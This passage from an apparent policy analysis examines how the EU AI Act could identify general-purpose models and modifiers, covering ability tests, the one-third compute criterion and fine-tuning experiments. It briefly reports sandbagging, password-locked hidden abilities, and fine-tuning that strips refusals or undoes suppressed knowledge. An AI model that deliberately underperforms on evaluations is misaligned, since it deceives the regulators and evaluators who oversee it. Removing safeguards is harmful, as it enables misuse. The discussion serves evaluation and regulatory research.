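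The language model GPT-4o applied the guides to every question. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters (average correlation 0.86). All the questions in this first version of ADeLe are text, so it cannot yet test an image generator.

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues set aside every question that makes a higher demand on something else. They then plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

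p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where p is the chance of success, d the level of demand and k the steepness of the curve. The ability score is a, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, answered about 62% of the 3,785 questions in which knowledge of natural science was the main demand, and the curve gave it a score of 4.3. If someone added many more of the hardest questions, the percentage would fall but the score would stay about the same. This is a real advantage for a legal test, because a provider could not improve a model's score just by picking easier questions.

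Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which new questions a model would get right, and their predictions were more accurate than those of other methods when the questions came from unfamiliar tasks. This is some evidence that the scores measure abilities that carry over across tasks, as a measure of generality should.

A score of 4 still needs a meaning outside the test. Burden and colleagues propose linking the levels to human performance, so that roughly one person in 10^l could solve a question at level l, or one in a thousand at level 3. This is hard to do at the top of the scale, since checking a level-5 question directly would mean giving it to about 100,000 people. They suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts for the hardest ones. They would also have to decide whose performance to use, because people with scientific training would do much better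 on some questions than the general public.

### How much depends on the threshold

Burden and colleagues illustrated the method with 15 language models, none of them recent as of late 2026. They compared three ways of averaging a model's scores. The arithmetic mean lets strengths offset weaknesses, the geometric mean does so less, and the harmonic mean penalises weaknesses most. The table shows six of the models.

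| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen, 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |

The choice of average has almost no effect on these results, but the choice of threshold has a large effect. Eight of the 15 models would count as general-purpose with a threshold of 3.0 or 3.5, four with 4.0, and only o1 with 4.5. The researchers leave the choice to the authorities but write favourably of 4.0 as the point at which models that people intuitively consider general, such as GPT-4o, qualify. By their own figures, however, GPT-4o would narrowly miss that threshold, while a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a stronger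 model's answers would pass.

The three averages agree because these models have fairly even abilities, which specialist models may not have. An imaginary maths model that scores 5 for reasoning and abstraction but 3 for comprehension and attention would have an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.87 and a harmonic mean of 3.75. With a threshold of 4.0, it would be general-purpose only under the arithmetic mean. So the finding that the choice of average hardly matters probably does not extend to specialist models, for which the definition is hardest to apply.

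Burden and colleagues also consider counting the domains in which a model reaches the threshold. The imaginary maths model would qualify if the law required two domains out of four, but not if it required three, a rule the researchers suggest as one possibility. They found that small changes like this altered the status of several real models. Requiring models to reach the threshold in every domain would exclude those that fall short in only one.

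A regulator would also have to revise the threshold regularly, because ADeLe's scale is absolute and more models pass a fixed mark as the technology improves. The same is true of 10^23 FLOP, but a developer can work out whether a model will exceed a compute threshold before finishing it. A provider can't get a test score until there is a model to test, and small differences in that score could change the status of a model near the threshold.

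### What may a model use during the test?

A model's score depends on the help it gets. Burden and colleagues point out that web search or a calculator can let a model perform tasks it otherwise could not. They would allow such tools, as long as the evaluator specifies them in advance and gives every model the same ones. The evaluator must also fix the prompt format and other settings, and nobody may help the model during the test. Worked examples are acceptable at least as a way of giving instructions, since they mention them when explaining which models to exclude.

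Their testing conditions do not mention fine-tuning, so the evaluator presumably tests the weights as the provider supplies them, with whatever prompts and tools the protocol allows. This broadly fits the elicited reading of Article 3(63).

Evaluators who leave out fine-tuning also lose one way of finding hidden abilities. Burden and colleagues want protocols to prevent "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test, and suggest controlled environments with restricted access to the questions. Restricting access stops a developer from preparing the model for particular questions, but it would not reveal the abilities that Greenblatt and Roger locked behind a password. A little fine-tuning on good demonstrations often revealed them. An evaluator could give every model the same small amount of fine-tuning, just as every model gets the same tools, but someone would have to decide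 how much training a model can receive before the test no longer measures the original model.

### Learning during a task is not the same as retraining

One of the four domains, "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction", measures learning that happens while the model is answering a question, not how readily it adapts to new work. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the full scoring guide, with examples, when their work appeared in *Nature*. Recalling the name of Abraham Lincoln's father rates 0, working out what a "brolly" is from a sentence about rain rates 2, and finding good tactics in Chinese chess through trial and observation, with no previous experience of the game, rates 3.

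The model's weights stay the same throughout such a task. The model uses the information in front of it, and unless someone saves that information, it won't be available in the next user's session. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and its cost depends on factors the score doesn't measure, such as the number of parameters, the amount of training data and how much of the new skill the model already has.

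A model can easily be good at learning new tasks through fine-tuning but not through prompting, or the reverse. Whisper cannot follow written instructions, so it would probably not be tested, yet researchers have adapted it to several new tasks by training it further. Conversely, a very large language model might learn a new game within one conversation but still take a lot of compute to retrain, because each training token requires more compute in a larger model.

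The score doesn't even isolate learning within a task. Zhou and colleagues found that questions with high demands in this domain also tend to have high demands for logical reasoning and for monitoring one's own thinking, so a model that reasons well will tend to score high on learning too. To measure how hard a model is to adapt, an evaluator would have to retrain it and record how much data and compute it needed to reach a given level.

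### The two methods applied to one maths model

Qwen's smallest maths model shows how far the two methods can differ. It meets the compute criterion, so the Commission would presume that it is general-purpose. Burden and colleagues tested it only in a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text from its reasoning model R1. That 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model scored 2.85, below all the thresholds they examined, which ranged from 3 to 4. Qwen's original would probably have scored even lower, since DeepSeek's fine-tuning was meant to improve its reasoning.

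This disagreement seems to arise mainly because the illustration's thresholds are much stricter than 10^23 FLOP, rather than because the maths model is specialised. Llama 3.2 1B is an ordinary general language model, and its published training figures match one of the Commission's worked examples, at 6.5×10^23 FLOP. It comfortably meets the compute criterion but scored only 1.61. A regulator who wanted the test to cover Llama 3.2 1B would have to set the threshold at about 1.6, and the maths model would then qualify easily.

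Burden and colleagues also plotted ability against training compute, but their compute figures seem too low to compare with the Commission's threshold, so the plot probably can't be used to convert one threshold into the other. Its compute axis stops at about 10^22 FLOP, while the standard formula gives roughly 3.6×10^25 for the largest Llama model in the study, which has 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens. The plot may still show correctly that ability rises with compute.

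DeepSeek's version of the maths model scored higher than both GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama model with 11 billion parameters, which scored 2.63. A test of abilities can therefore detect breadth that a specialist model has gained through fine-tuning, but only after someone has done the fine-tuning. The compute criterion would hardly reflect that gain. DeepSeek released its version in January 2025, about four months after Qwen released the original. A regulator who wanted to know in September 2024 what abilities the maths model could gain would have had to retrain it first, and neither the Commission's guidelines nor the proposed test requires that.

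## When does someone who fine-tunes a model become its provider?

A regulator who assesses a model at release will miss abilities that someone adds later. The AI Act may still cover those abilities if the person who adds them becomes a provider, with a provider's duties. Under Recital 97, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act does not specify when this makes the fine-tuner responsible.

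The European Commission gives its answer in the July 2025 guidelines. A downstream modifier is someone who changes a general-purpose AI model and is neither its original provider nor acting for that provider. In the Commission's view, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third criterion indicates when this has happened: the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. (In the version dated 18 July 2025 the criterion is in paragraph 63, although the Commission's own cross-references give it as paragraph 60. Three earlier bullet points seem to have picked up paragraph numbers by mistake.)

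### Why a third?

The basic idea comes from product law. Under the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" meant to alter its performance, purpose or type.

The Commission justifies the threshold by the duties that a modifier takes on after crossing it. Regulators and companies that build on the model may need to know about a change of this size, so the modifier should document it. A modification that uses this much compute probably also uses a lot of new data, which may raise copyright questions. If the original model has systemic risk, its provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would alter that risk, so the modifier has to assess it. These are good reasons for having a threshold, but they do not explain why it should be a third rather than, say, a tenth. The Commission cites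 no measurements of how much models change with different amounts of further training.

The threshold is a share of the original model's training compute, not a fixed number, because larger models need more compute to process the same data. People who modify larger models would therefore reach a fixed threshold with less data. With a share, the number of parameters cancels out, at least when the modifier fine-tunes all the weights, so the modifier becomes a provider after using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

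This also means that a smaller model can have a higher threshold than a larger one. One of the Commission's example models has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. Another has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion. A modifier could therefore train the larger model on 4 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, but the smaller one on 12 trillion. The Commission does not discuss this difference.

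In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion for becoming a provider. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because it expects modifiers to use more compute over time. In an FAQ on the guidelines, it says more strongly that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

### A worked example

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, the original training took

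6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 6.3×10^24 FLOP.

A third of that is 2.1×10^24 FLOP, enough to train on another 5 trillion tokens. If the company fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens, it uses 4.2×10^19 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the threshold.

The Commission sets a fallback threshold for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the compute used to train the original model and cannot estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) if it does not. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the fallback would lower the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 79 billion. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would still use only about 1/800 of the threshold compute.

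The fallback is roughly the lowest threshold that the normal rule could produce, since most general-purpose models took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Modifiers therefore have a reason to find out how much compute the original model took. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, so the number they lack for estimating compute will usually be the amount of training data.

The Weibo team that retrained Qwen's smallest maths model would not have become a provider under either threshold. A third of the compute used to train the general model is about 5.5×10^22 FLOP, and the team used at most about an eighth of that.

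### Which compute counts, and how distillation fits in

For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. It is unclear whether this includes the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. If it does not, the Weibo run used even less countable compute than its chip-hours suggest.

The Commission uses a broader count of compute for models with systemic risk and for deciding whether a model belongs in that tier. This count includes the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data.

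Neither count includes the training of the teacher model in distillation. Suppose the company in the example uses a teacher with 400 billion parameters, whose own training could easily have taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The company uses it to generate a billion tokens of answers, then fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on the best 100 million. At about two operations per parameter for each token, generating the answers takes 8×10^20 FLOP, and the fine-tuning takes 4.2×10^19. Even if both counted, they would total only about 1/2,500 of the one-third threshold.

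The Commission does not explain this choice. If the teacher's training counted, almost any student of a leading model would be in the systemic-risk tier, including small and fairly weak ones.

### When the original provider does the training

The one-third criterion does not apply to a provider that fine-tunes its own model. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release. It defines the lifecycle broadly because techniques such as distillation, weight merging and quantisation (storing weights less precisely) make it hard to distinguish one model from another.

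If Qwen itself had taught its maths model to program, the Commission would have considered the result the same model. If that model is general-purpose, Qwen might have had to update its summary of the training data. The Weibo team did the training instead and had no obligations under the criterion.

The lifecycle rule also affects deadlines. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the Commission applies this date to the model's whole lifecycle. Qwen could therefore presumably retrain its 2024 model today and keep the 2027 deadline. But a downstream modifier who crossed the one-third threshold today would be releasing a new model and would probably have to comply at once.

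When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, it can be unclear which of them has modified it. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and it suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, the modifier would probably be the original provider if the customer fine-tunes through an interface, and the customer if they download the model. If the original provider counts as the modifier, the customer's version presumably becomes part of the original model's lifecycle, however much compute the customer paid for.

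### What the new provider has to do

For a model without systemic risk, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document the changes and the new training data for regulators and companies that build on the model. The copyright policy and the public summary of training data cover only the data used in the modification. A modifier based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. The exemptions for free and open-source models presumably apply here too.

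A modifier who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk has many more duties. The Commission presumes that the modified model is still in the stricter tier, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission does not limit these duties to the modification. It can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

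The modifier can contest the classification by showing that the model's abilities no longer match those of the most advanced models. This could help someone who used a very large training run to turn a leading model into a model specialized for a narrow task. Safeguards are not a valid argument because the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

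All of this applies only if the modifier places the model on the EU market, but that can happen without a public release. As Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns, companies cannot assume that a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, sets out the conditions in recital 97. A company escapes the duties if it uses its model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, and if the model has no systemic risk. CERRE points out that a model in a back office can gradually become essential to a service for customers, and the exemption would then end. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper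 appeared.)

### Cases the Commission did not work through

A modification can take a model past 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for presumed systemic risk, while using less than a third of the original training compute. For example, if the original training took 9×10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2×10^24, the modification uses about 22% of the original compute and brings the total to 1.1×10^25. A single modification this small can cross the threshold only if the original training took between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding a third to anything less would not reach 10^25.

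The Commission has not explained who, if anyone, must notify it in such a case. The modifier could argue that 22% more training may change a model very little, and that under the guidelines a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant. However, the one-third criterion is only indicative, whereas the 10^25 threshold is in the Act. The broader count also includes compute inherited with existing weights, and a move into the stricter tier looks like a significant change in systemic risk. CERRE also assumes that a modification can move a model into that tier.

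If the modifier were not the provider, nobody would be responsible for the modified model, because the original provider's lifecycle covers only work done by that provider or on its behalf. The better reading is probably that the modifier must notify the Commission and can then argue that the model does not belong in the stricter tier.

The criterion also assumes that the original model was general-purpose. Someone might take a specialist model that falls outside the definition, such as a speech transcriber, and fine-tune it until it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A fine-tuner who places the result on the market seems to meet the Act's definition of a provider, however little compute they used. There is also no earlier provider of a general-purpose model to share the responsibility. This reading fits the text best, but it has the odd result that the same amount of fine-tuning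 could make someone a provider if the original model was narrow but not if it was already general.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The Act's rule on "substantial modification" is easy to confuse with the one-third criterion because both can make a modifier into a provider and both derive from the *Blue Guide*. But the substantial modification rule concerns high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for uses such as recruitment, education and medical care.

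As CERRE explains, Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the system's original conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. Under Article 25, anyone who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the system needs a new assessment. Someone who gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk also becomes its provider under that article.

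| | One-third criterion | Substantial modification |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | General-purpose AI models | High-risk AI systems |
| Legal basis | Commission guidelines, not binding | Articles 3(23) and 25 of the Act |
| Trigger | Further training with over a third of the original compute | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
| Possible without any training? | No | Yes |
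| Main consequence | Duties for model providers | New conformity assessment |

In one of CERRE's examples, a shop chain buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department later feeds it performance reviews so that it can also assess staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, although the compute could be trivial. In another example, a company builds a recruitment tool on a general chat system by writing a prompt that ranks CVs, and becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing any weights. Conversely, a company could train a general model on another 5 trillion tokens without coming under Article 25, as long as nobody uses the model for a high-risk purpose.

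If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes that its provider predicted and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The one-third criterion has no such exception. Companies do not have to comply with the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028, according to CERRE's account of the deal on the 2026 amendment.

### Small datasets can make a large difference

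The most obvious objection to the one-third criterion is that it measures how much someone trained a model, when the legal question is how much the model changed. The Weibo run shows how much the two can differ, as do the experiments in the next section.

In its FAQ, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third, which a fine-tuner could reasonably take as a firm rule. The Commission also attached explicit exceptions to its compute test for general-purpose models, but none to the one-third criterion. Both points weaken the defence that the criterion is only indicative, which rests on the Commission's promise to assess cases individually and on the argument that a small run that transformed a model would still be a "significant change".

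A better defence is that the criterion is practical. A small team can work out its compute before it starts, but it would need many tests to find out whether it had significantly changed the model's abilities. For ordinary models the public would gain little from those tests, since the resulting duties are mostly paperwork about the modification. The defence is weaker for models with systemic risk. Someone who used a small dataset to remove such a model's safeguards might significantly increase its risk, but would have no duty under the criterion to assess or reduce it.

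### What is a "model"?

The Act defines general-purpose AI models but not AI models. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and examined over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which described a model only as part of a system. They argue that this makes it hard to tell whether someone has modified a model or the software around it.

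Under one proposed definition for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, while a system adds an interface for inputs and outputs, and perhaps other components. A component counts as part of the model if it is necessary for producing outputs, changes during training and usually stays fixed afterwards. The trained parameters meet this test, but a system prompt (standing instructions that a company gives the model) and a database that the model can consult do not. A LoRA addition would seem to meet it, since it consists of trained numbers that the model uses to produce its outputs.

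This uncertainty hardly affects the one-third criterion, because writing a prompt or connecting a database uses no training compute. It matters more for the underlying question of whether a modification has significantly changed the model's capabilities. A company can make a model much more useful by giving it tools and good instructions. Under the definition Sun and colleagues propose, that company has built a new system without modifying the model, so it would not become a model provider, however large the improvement.

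The Commission prefers a broad reading of "model." This works for a provider's own updates, which all belong to one lifecycle, but it does not settle which changes by an outsider count as changes to the model.

### Staying under the line

Companies may also choose their methods to avoid the rules. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose "avoision". They wrote before the guidelines appeared, so they discuss the 10^25 threshold and substantial modification, not the one-third criterion. They suggest that developers could distil a large model into one below the 10^25 threshold, or spread training over so many devices that the compute is hard to measure. They add that a company using a high-risk system could adjust it with prompts instead of fine-tuning and argue that it had made no substantial modification.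 They acknowledge that there was little evidence of companies doing this in response to the Act, and rely mostly on examples from other areas of law.

Few fine-tuners have any reason to avoid the one-third threshold, because they are far below it and the duties beyond it are usually light. A company planning a very large training run on a model with systemic risk has more reason to avoid it. Such a company could rely more on distillation, since the compute used to train the teacher model does not count. The Commission also accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the company could in good faith report a modification as 31% of the original compute, which is under the threshold, when the true figure was 40%.

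Splitting the work into rounds would be even simpler. If a company trains a model in three rounds, each using 30% of the compute spent up to that point, it more than doubles the total even though no round exceeds a third. The Commission does not state whether a modifier must add the rounds together. For high-risk systems, CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates has become substantial. The same check would be easier for models, because regulators could add up the compute from each round.

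## How much ability can a little training add?

The European Commission's one-third criterion uses compute as an indicator of how much a modifier has changed a model. Experiments since 2023 suggest that compute is a poor indicator, at least for mathematics, science and programming, where researchers have produced large gains with less than a thousandth of the original compute. They have had less success where pretraining left out the relevant material, and with a model whose developer had already trained it heavily to reason.

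### Gains expressed as extra compute

Ten more points on a maths test and ten more points on a general knowledge quiz are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such improvements into training compute. Suppose that a developer trains a model with compute C and then improves its score by fine-tuning. If an ordinary model would need compute C′ to reach the same score without that step, then

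compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute used in pretraining. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. On those tests, the fine-tuning therefore improved performance by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

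| What the fine-tuning taught | Cost as a share of original training | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a web browser | 0.01% | Over 13 |
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | 0.1% | Over 20 on three kinds of test |
| Following instructions | 0.31% | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tests |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations | 2.5% | About 10 |
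| Science and mathematics, from carefully cleaned text | 10% | About 5 in science; over 67 in mathematics |

Most of the methods in the review had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. By comparison, a modifier who just reaches the one-third threshold multiplies the model's total compute by only 1.33. None of the methods in the table comes near that threshold.

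Davidson and colleagues worked from scores in other people's papers rather than running their own experiments. They could often calculate only a lower limit, and had little confidence in any single figure. Their measure is also a poor guide to generality, because more pretraining tends to improve a model at almost everything, whereas fine-tuning often improves it in one area, as the row on following instructions shows. The review is good evidence that someone can add a particular skill with a little training, but Article 3(63) requires a wide range of skills.

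### Reasoning from a thousand examples

The figures became more extreme once developers had models that reason at length before answering, because other models could learn from their written reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, each with a worked solution from one of Google's Gemini models. The run took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts its cost at a few tens of dollars.

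The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 correct answers to 15. A technique applied while the model was running added two more correct answers. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the software inserted the word "Wait", and the model continued and sometimes corrected its mistakes.

The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and the model went through them five times, for a total of 23.5 million tokens. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen pretrained this family of models on 18 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning therefore used about 0.00013% of the original compute. To reach the one-third threshold, the team would have had to train on about 250,000 times as many tokens.

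That share leaves out the work of choosing the examples. Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions, had Gemini solve them, and filtered the results for quality, difficulty and variety. When they instead picked 1,000 at random from the better-quality examples, the model scored only 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 gave about the same result as training on the carefully selected 1,000, but took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. Most of the effort went into the data, but the team published it, so anyone who reuses it only has to do the training.

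A week later the team released a second version, trained on the same questions but with new solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Without the "Wait" trick, the first version scored 26.7% on AIME 2025 and the second scored 50.0%. Both were fine-tuned from weights that Qwen had released in September 2024, before R1 existed. The abilities that fine-tuning can produce from a fixed set of weights therefore grow as better models become available to write training data, and a developer who tests a model at release can't measure all of them.

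The recipe also needs little adjustment for other subjects. *m1* (2025) applies nearly the same settings to medical reasoning, where training a 7-billion-parameter model took only minutes on eight chips.

### What more distillation buys

DeepSeek itself fine-tuned six open-weight models on far more examples, about 800,000, produced largely with R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, so the two or three passes through the data used 8.6 to 12.9 billion tokens. For the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, this is 0.05% to 0.07% of the tokens used in pretraining.

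| Version of the 32-billion-parameter model | Worked examples | Share of original training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's general version | None | None | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 0.00013% | 50.0 | 56.6 |
| s1 with the "Wait" trick | 1,000 | 0.00013% | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's distilled version | 800,000 | 0.05–0.07% | 72.6 | 62.1 |

DeepSeek started from Qwen's base model, while the s1 team started from a version Qwen had already trained to follow instructions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The first thousand examples produced about half of the total gain in mathematics and more than half of the gain in science. None of these scores is impressive by the standards of late 2026, but for a legal test, how much the model gains for the cost of training matters more than how high it scores.

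Guo and colleagues also tried to get the same result without a teacher. They trained the base model by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, each with 512 attempts at problems. It reached 47.0% on AIME, about as good as s1 after its thousand examples and far behind the distilled version. It scored 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, the programming test, compared with 57.2% for the distilled version. Most of the work behind the gains from a little training had thus already gone into the teacher. R1's own training cost about $294,000, on top of a base model that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Under the Commission's guidelines, none of the compute used for either counts towards the student's total.

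In a more controlled experiment, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (*Scale or Reason?*, 2025) had one teacher model answer the same 1.3 million general prompts twice, once with its reasoning written out and once without. They then trained Qwen models of five sizes on each set of answers. On open-ended maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning scored 55.4%, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the answers without reasoning. If Qwen pretrained both models on the same amount of text, the larger one took nearly five times the compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 5, in line with the 2023 review.

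But reasoning examples are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary ones. Boizard and colleagues found that, for the same fine-tuning compute, a larger model with ordinary training usually did as well as or better than a smaller model trained on reasoning examples. On general multiple-choice questions, for instance, a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary training matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model using a fifth of the training compute. Someone who wants an ability with little compute may therefore do best to start from a larger open-weight model. This matters to a regulator assessing what people could make from one small model, because those people could choose a different model.

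### Can a specialist become general again?

DeepSeek's experiment is also one of the better tests of whether a specialised model can regain general abilities. The two smallest models it trained were Qwen's maths models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Qwen had made these by training general models on over a trillion further tokens of mathematics, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). DeepSeek's training examples included about 211,000 on programming, 10,000 on science and 178,000 on general tasks such as writing and translation.

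DeepSeek gave the same training to a general Llama model with 8 billion parameters, close in size to the larger maths specialist. The two models performed almost equally well.

| Test, after distillation | Former maths specialist (7B) | General model (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 55.5 | 50.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.1 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.6 | 39.6 |
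| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1189 | 1205 |

If narrowing had done lasting damage, the specialist should have fallen behind in science and programming, but it hardly did. DeepSeek's training used about 1% as many tokens as Qwen had used for the narrowing. However, the two models come from different families, and Guo and colleagues give no scores from before the training, so the comparison cannot show how much breadth the specialist had lost. All four tests also reward careful step-by-step reasoning, so they don't show whether the specialist could write a decent story or hold a conversation in Portuguese.

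The smaller specialist model gained less from DeepSeek's examples, scoring 16.9% on LiveCodeBench. Within the year, the Weibo team retrained the same model and reached 51.1% on another version of the test, so DeepSeek's result was not the limit of what the model could learn.

Breadth may come back so easily because fine-tuning usually puts only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes. A hidden ability then returns after a little more training on a task that needs it. This fits the puzzle experiments of Michaud and colleagues, in which brief retraining often restored part of a deleted skill.

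A model trained on narrow data may still have general abilities. Boizard and colleagues also trained their student models on only 300,000 maths problems. After learning from written-out reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 90.3% on general multiple-choice questions, compared with 90.4% for the same model trained on general prompts. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored only 8.2% on open-ended general tasks after learning from the reasoning, against 31.8% when it had learned from short answers to the same maths problems. A regulator can therefore learn something about a very small model from a label such as "trained for mathematics", but not much about a larger one.

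All these specialized models began as general ones. There is much less evidence about models that developers trained narrowly from the start. Researchers have taught Whisper new tasks, but these all involve sound, so they do not show that a little training could teach it unrelated work. In the closest experiment on language models, researchers removed one subject from the pretraining data and then tried to teach the model that subject.

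### When the material was missing

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first filtered out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. Their strict filter removed about 8% of the documents. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on a multiple-choice test of the filtered subject but did as well as the others on unrelated tests.

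The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about that subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the models remained substantially resistant throughout. When developers instead leave the knowledge in a model and try to suppress it afterwards, others can usually undo the suppression within a few hundred steps.

The 300 million tokens were equal to about 0.05% of the original training data, roughly the share DeepSeek used to make specialised maths models fairly good at programming.

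| Experiment | Share of original training | Did the model gain the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues: competition mathematics | 0.00013% | Yes, largely |
| Guo and colleagues: mathematics, science and programming | 0.05–0.07% | Yes |
| O'Brien and colleagues: a subject missing from pretraining | 0.05% | Only to a limited degree |

The obvious reason for the difference is that Qwen's models had read a lot about mathematics and programming in pretraining, whereas the filtered models had read almost nothing about the missing subject. If the removed documents were of average length, they held over 40 billion tokens, so 300 million could replace only a small part of them, though many of those documents were probably harmless and irrelevant because the filter deliberately removed too much. But the experiments also differ in other ways. DeepSeek used about 30 times as many tokens,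 and its examples were worked solutions from a strong teacher model. The filtered models were also fairly weak, because the team stopped training once its unfiltered model could answer half the questions on the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would with a search tool. None of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with this kind of retrieval. Burden and colleagues would let models use search in tests if every model gets the same tools. An evaluator who follows that rule might credit a model with an ability that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning had failed to give it.

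### How far could an expert push gpt-oss?

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous other people could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled adversary with a compute budget of at least a million dollars, which is at least ten thousand times what s1 cost. They fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, once for biology and once for cybersecurity.

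The model improved substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. Fine-tuning can weaken such safeguards. The model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the company's four biology tests, by a single point, and scored lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on another set of tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill. It also scored below o3 in cybersecurity.

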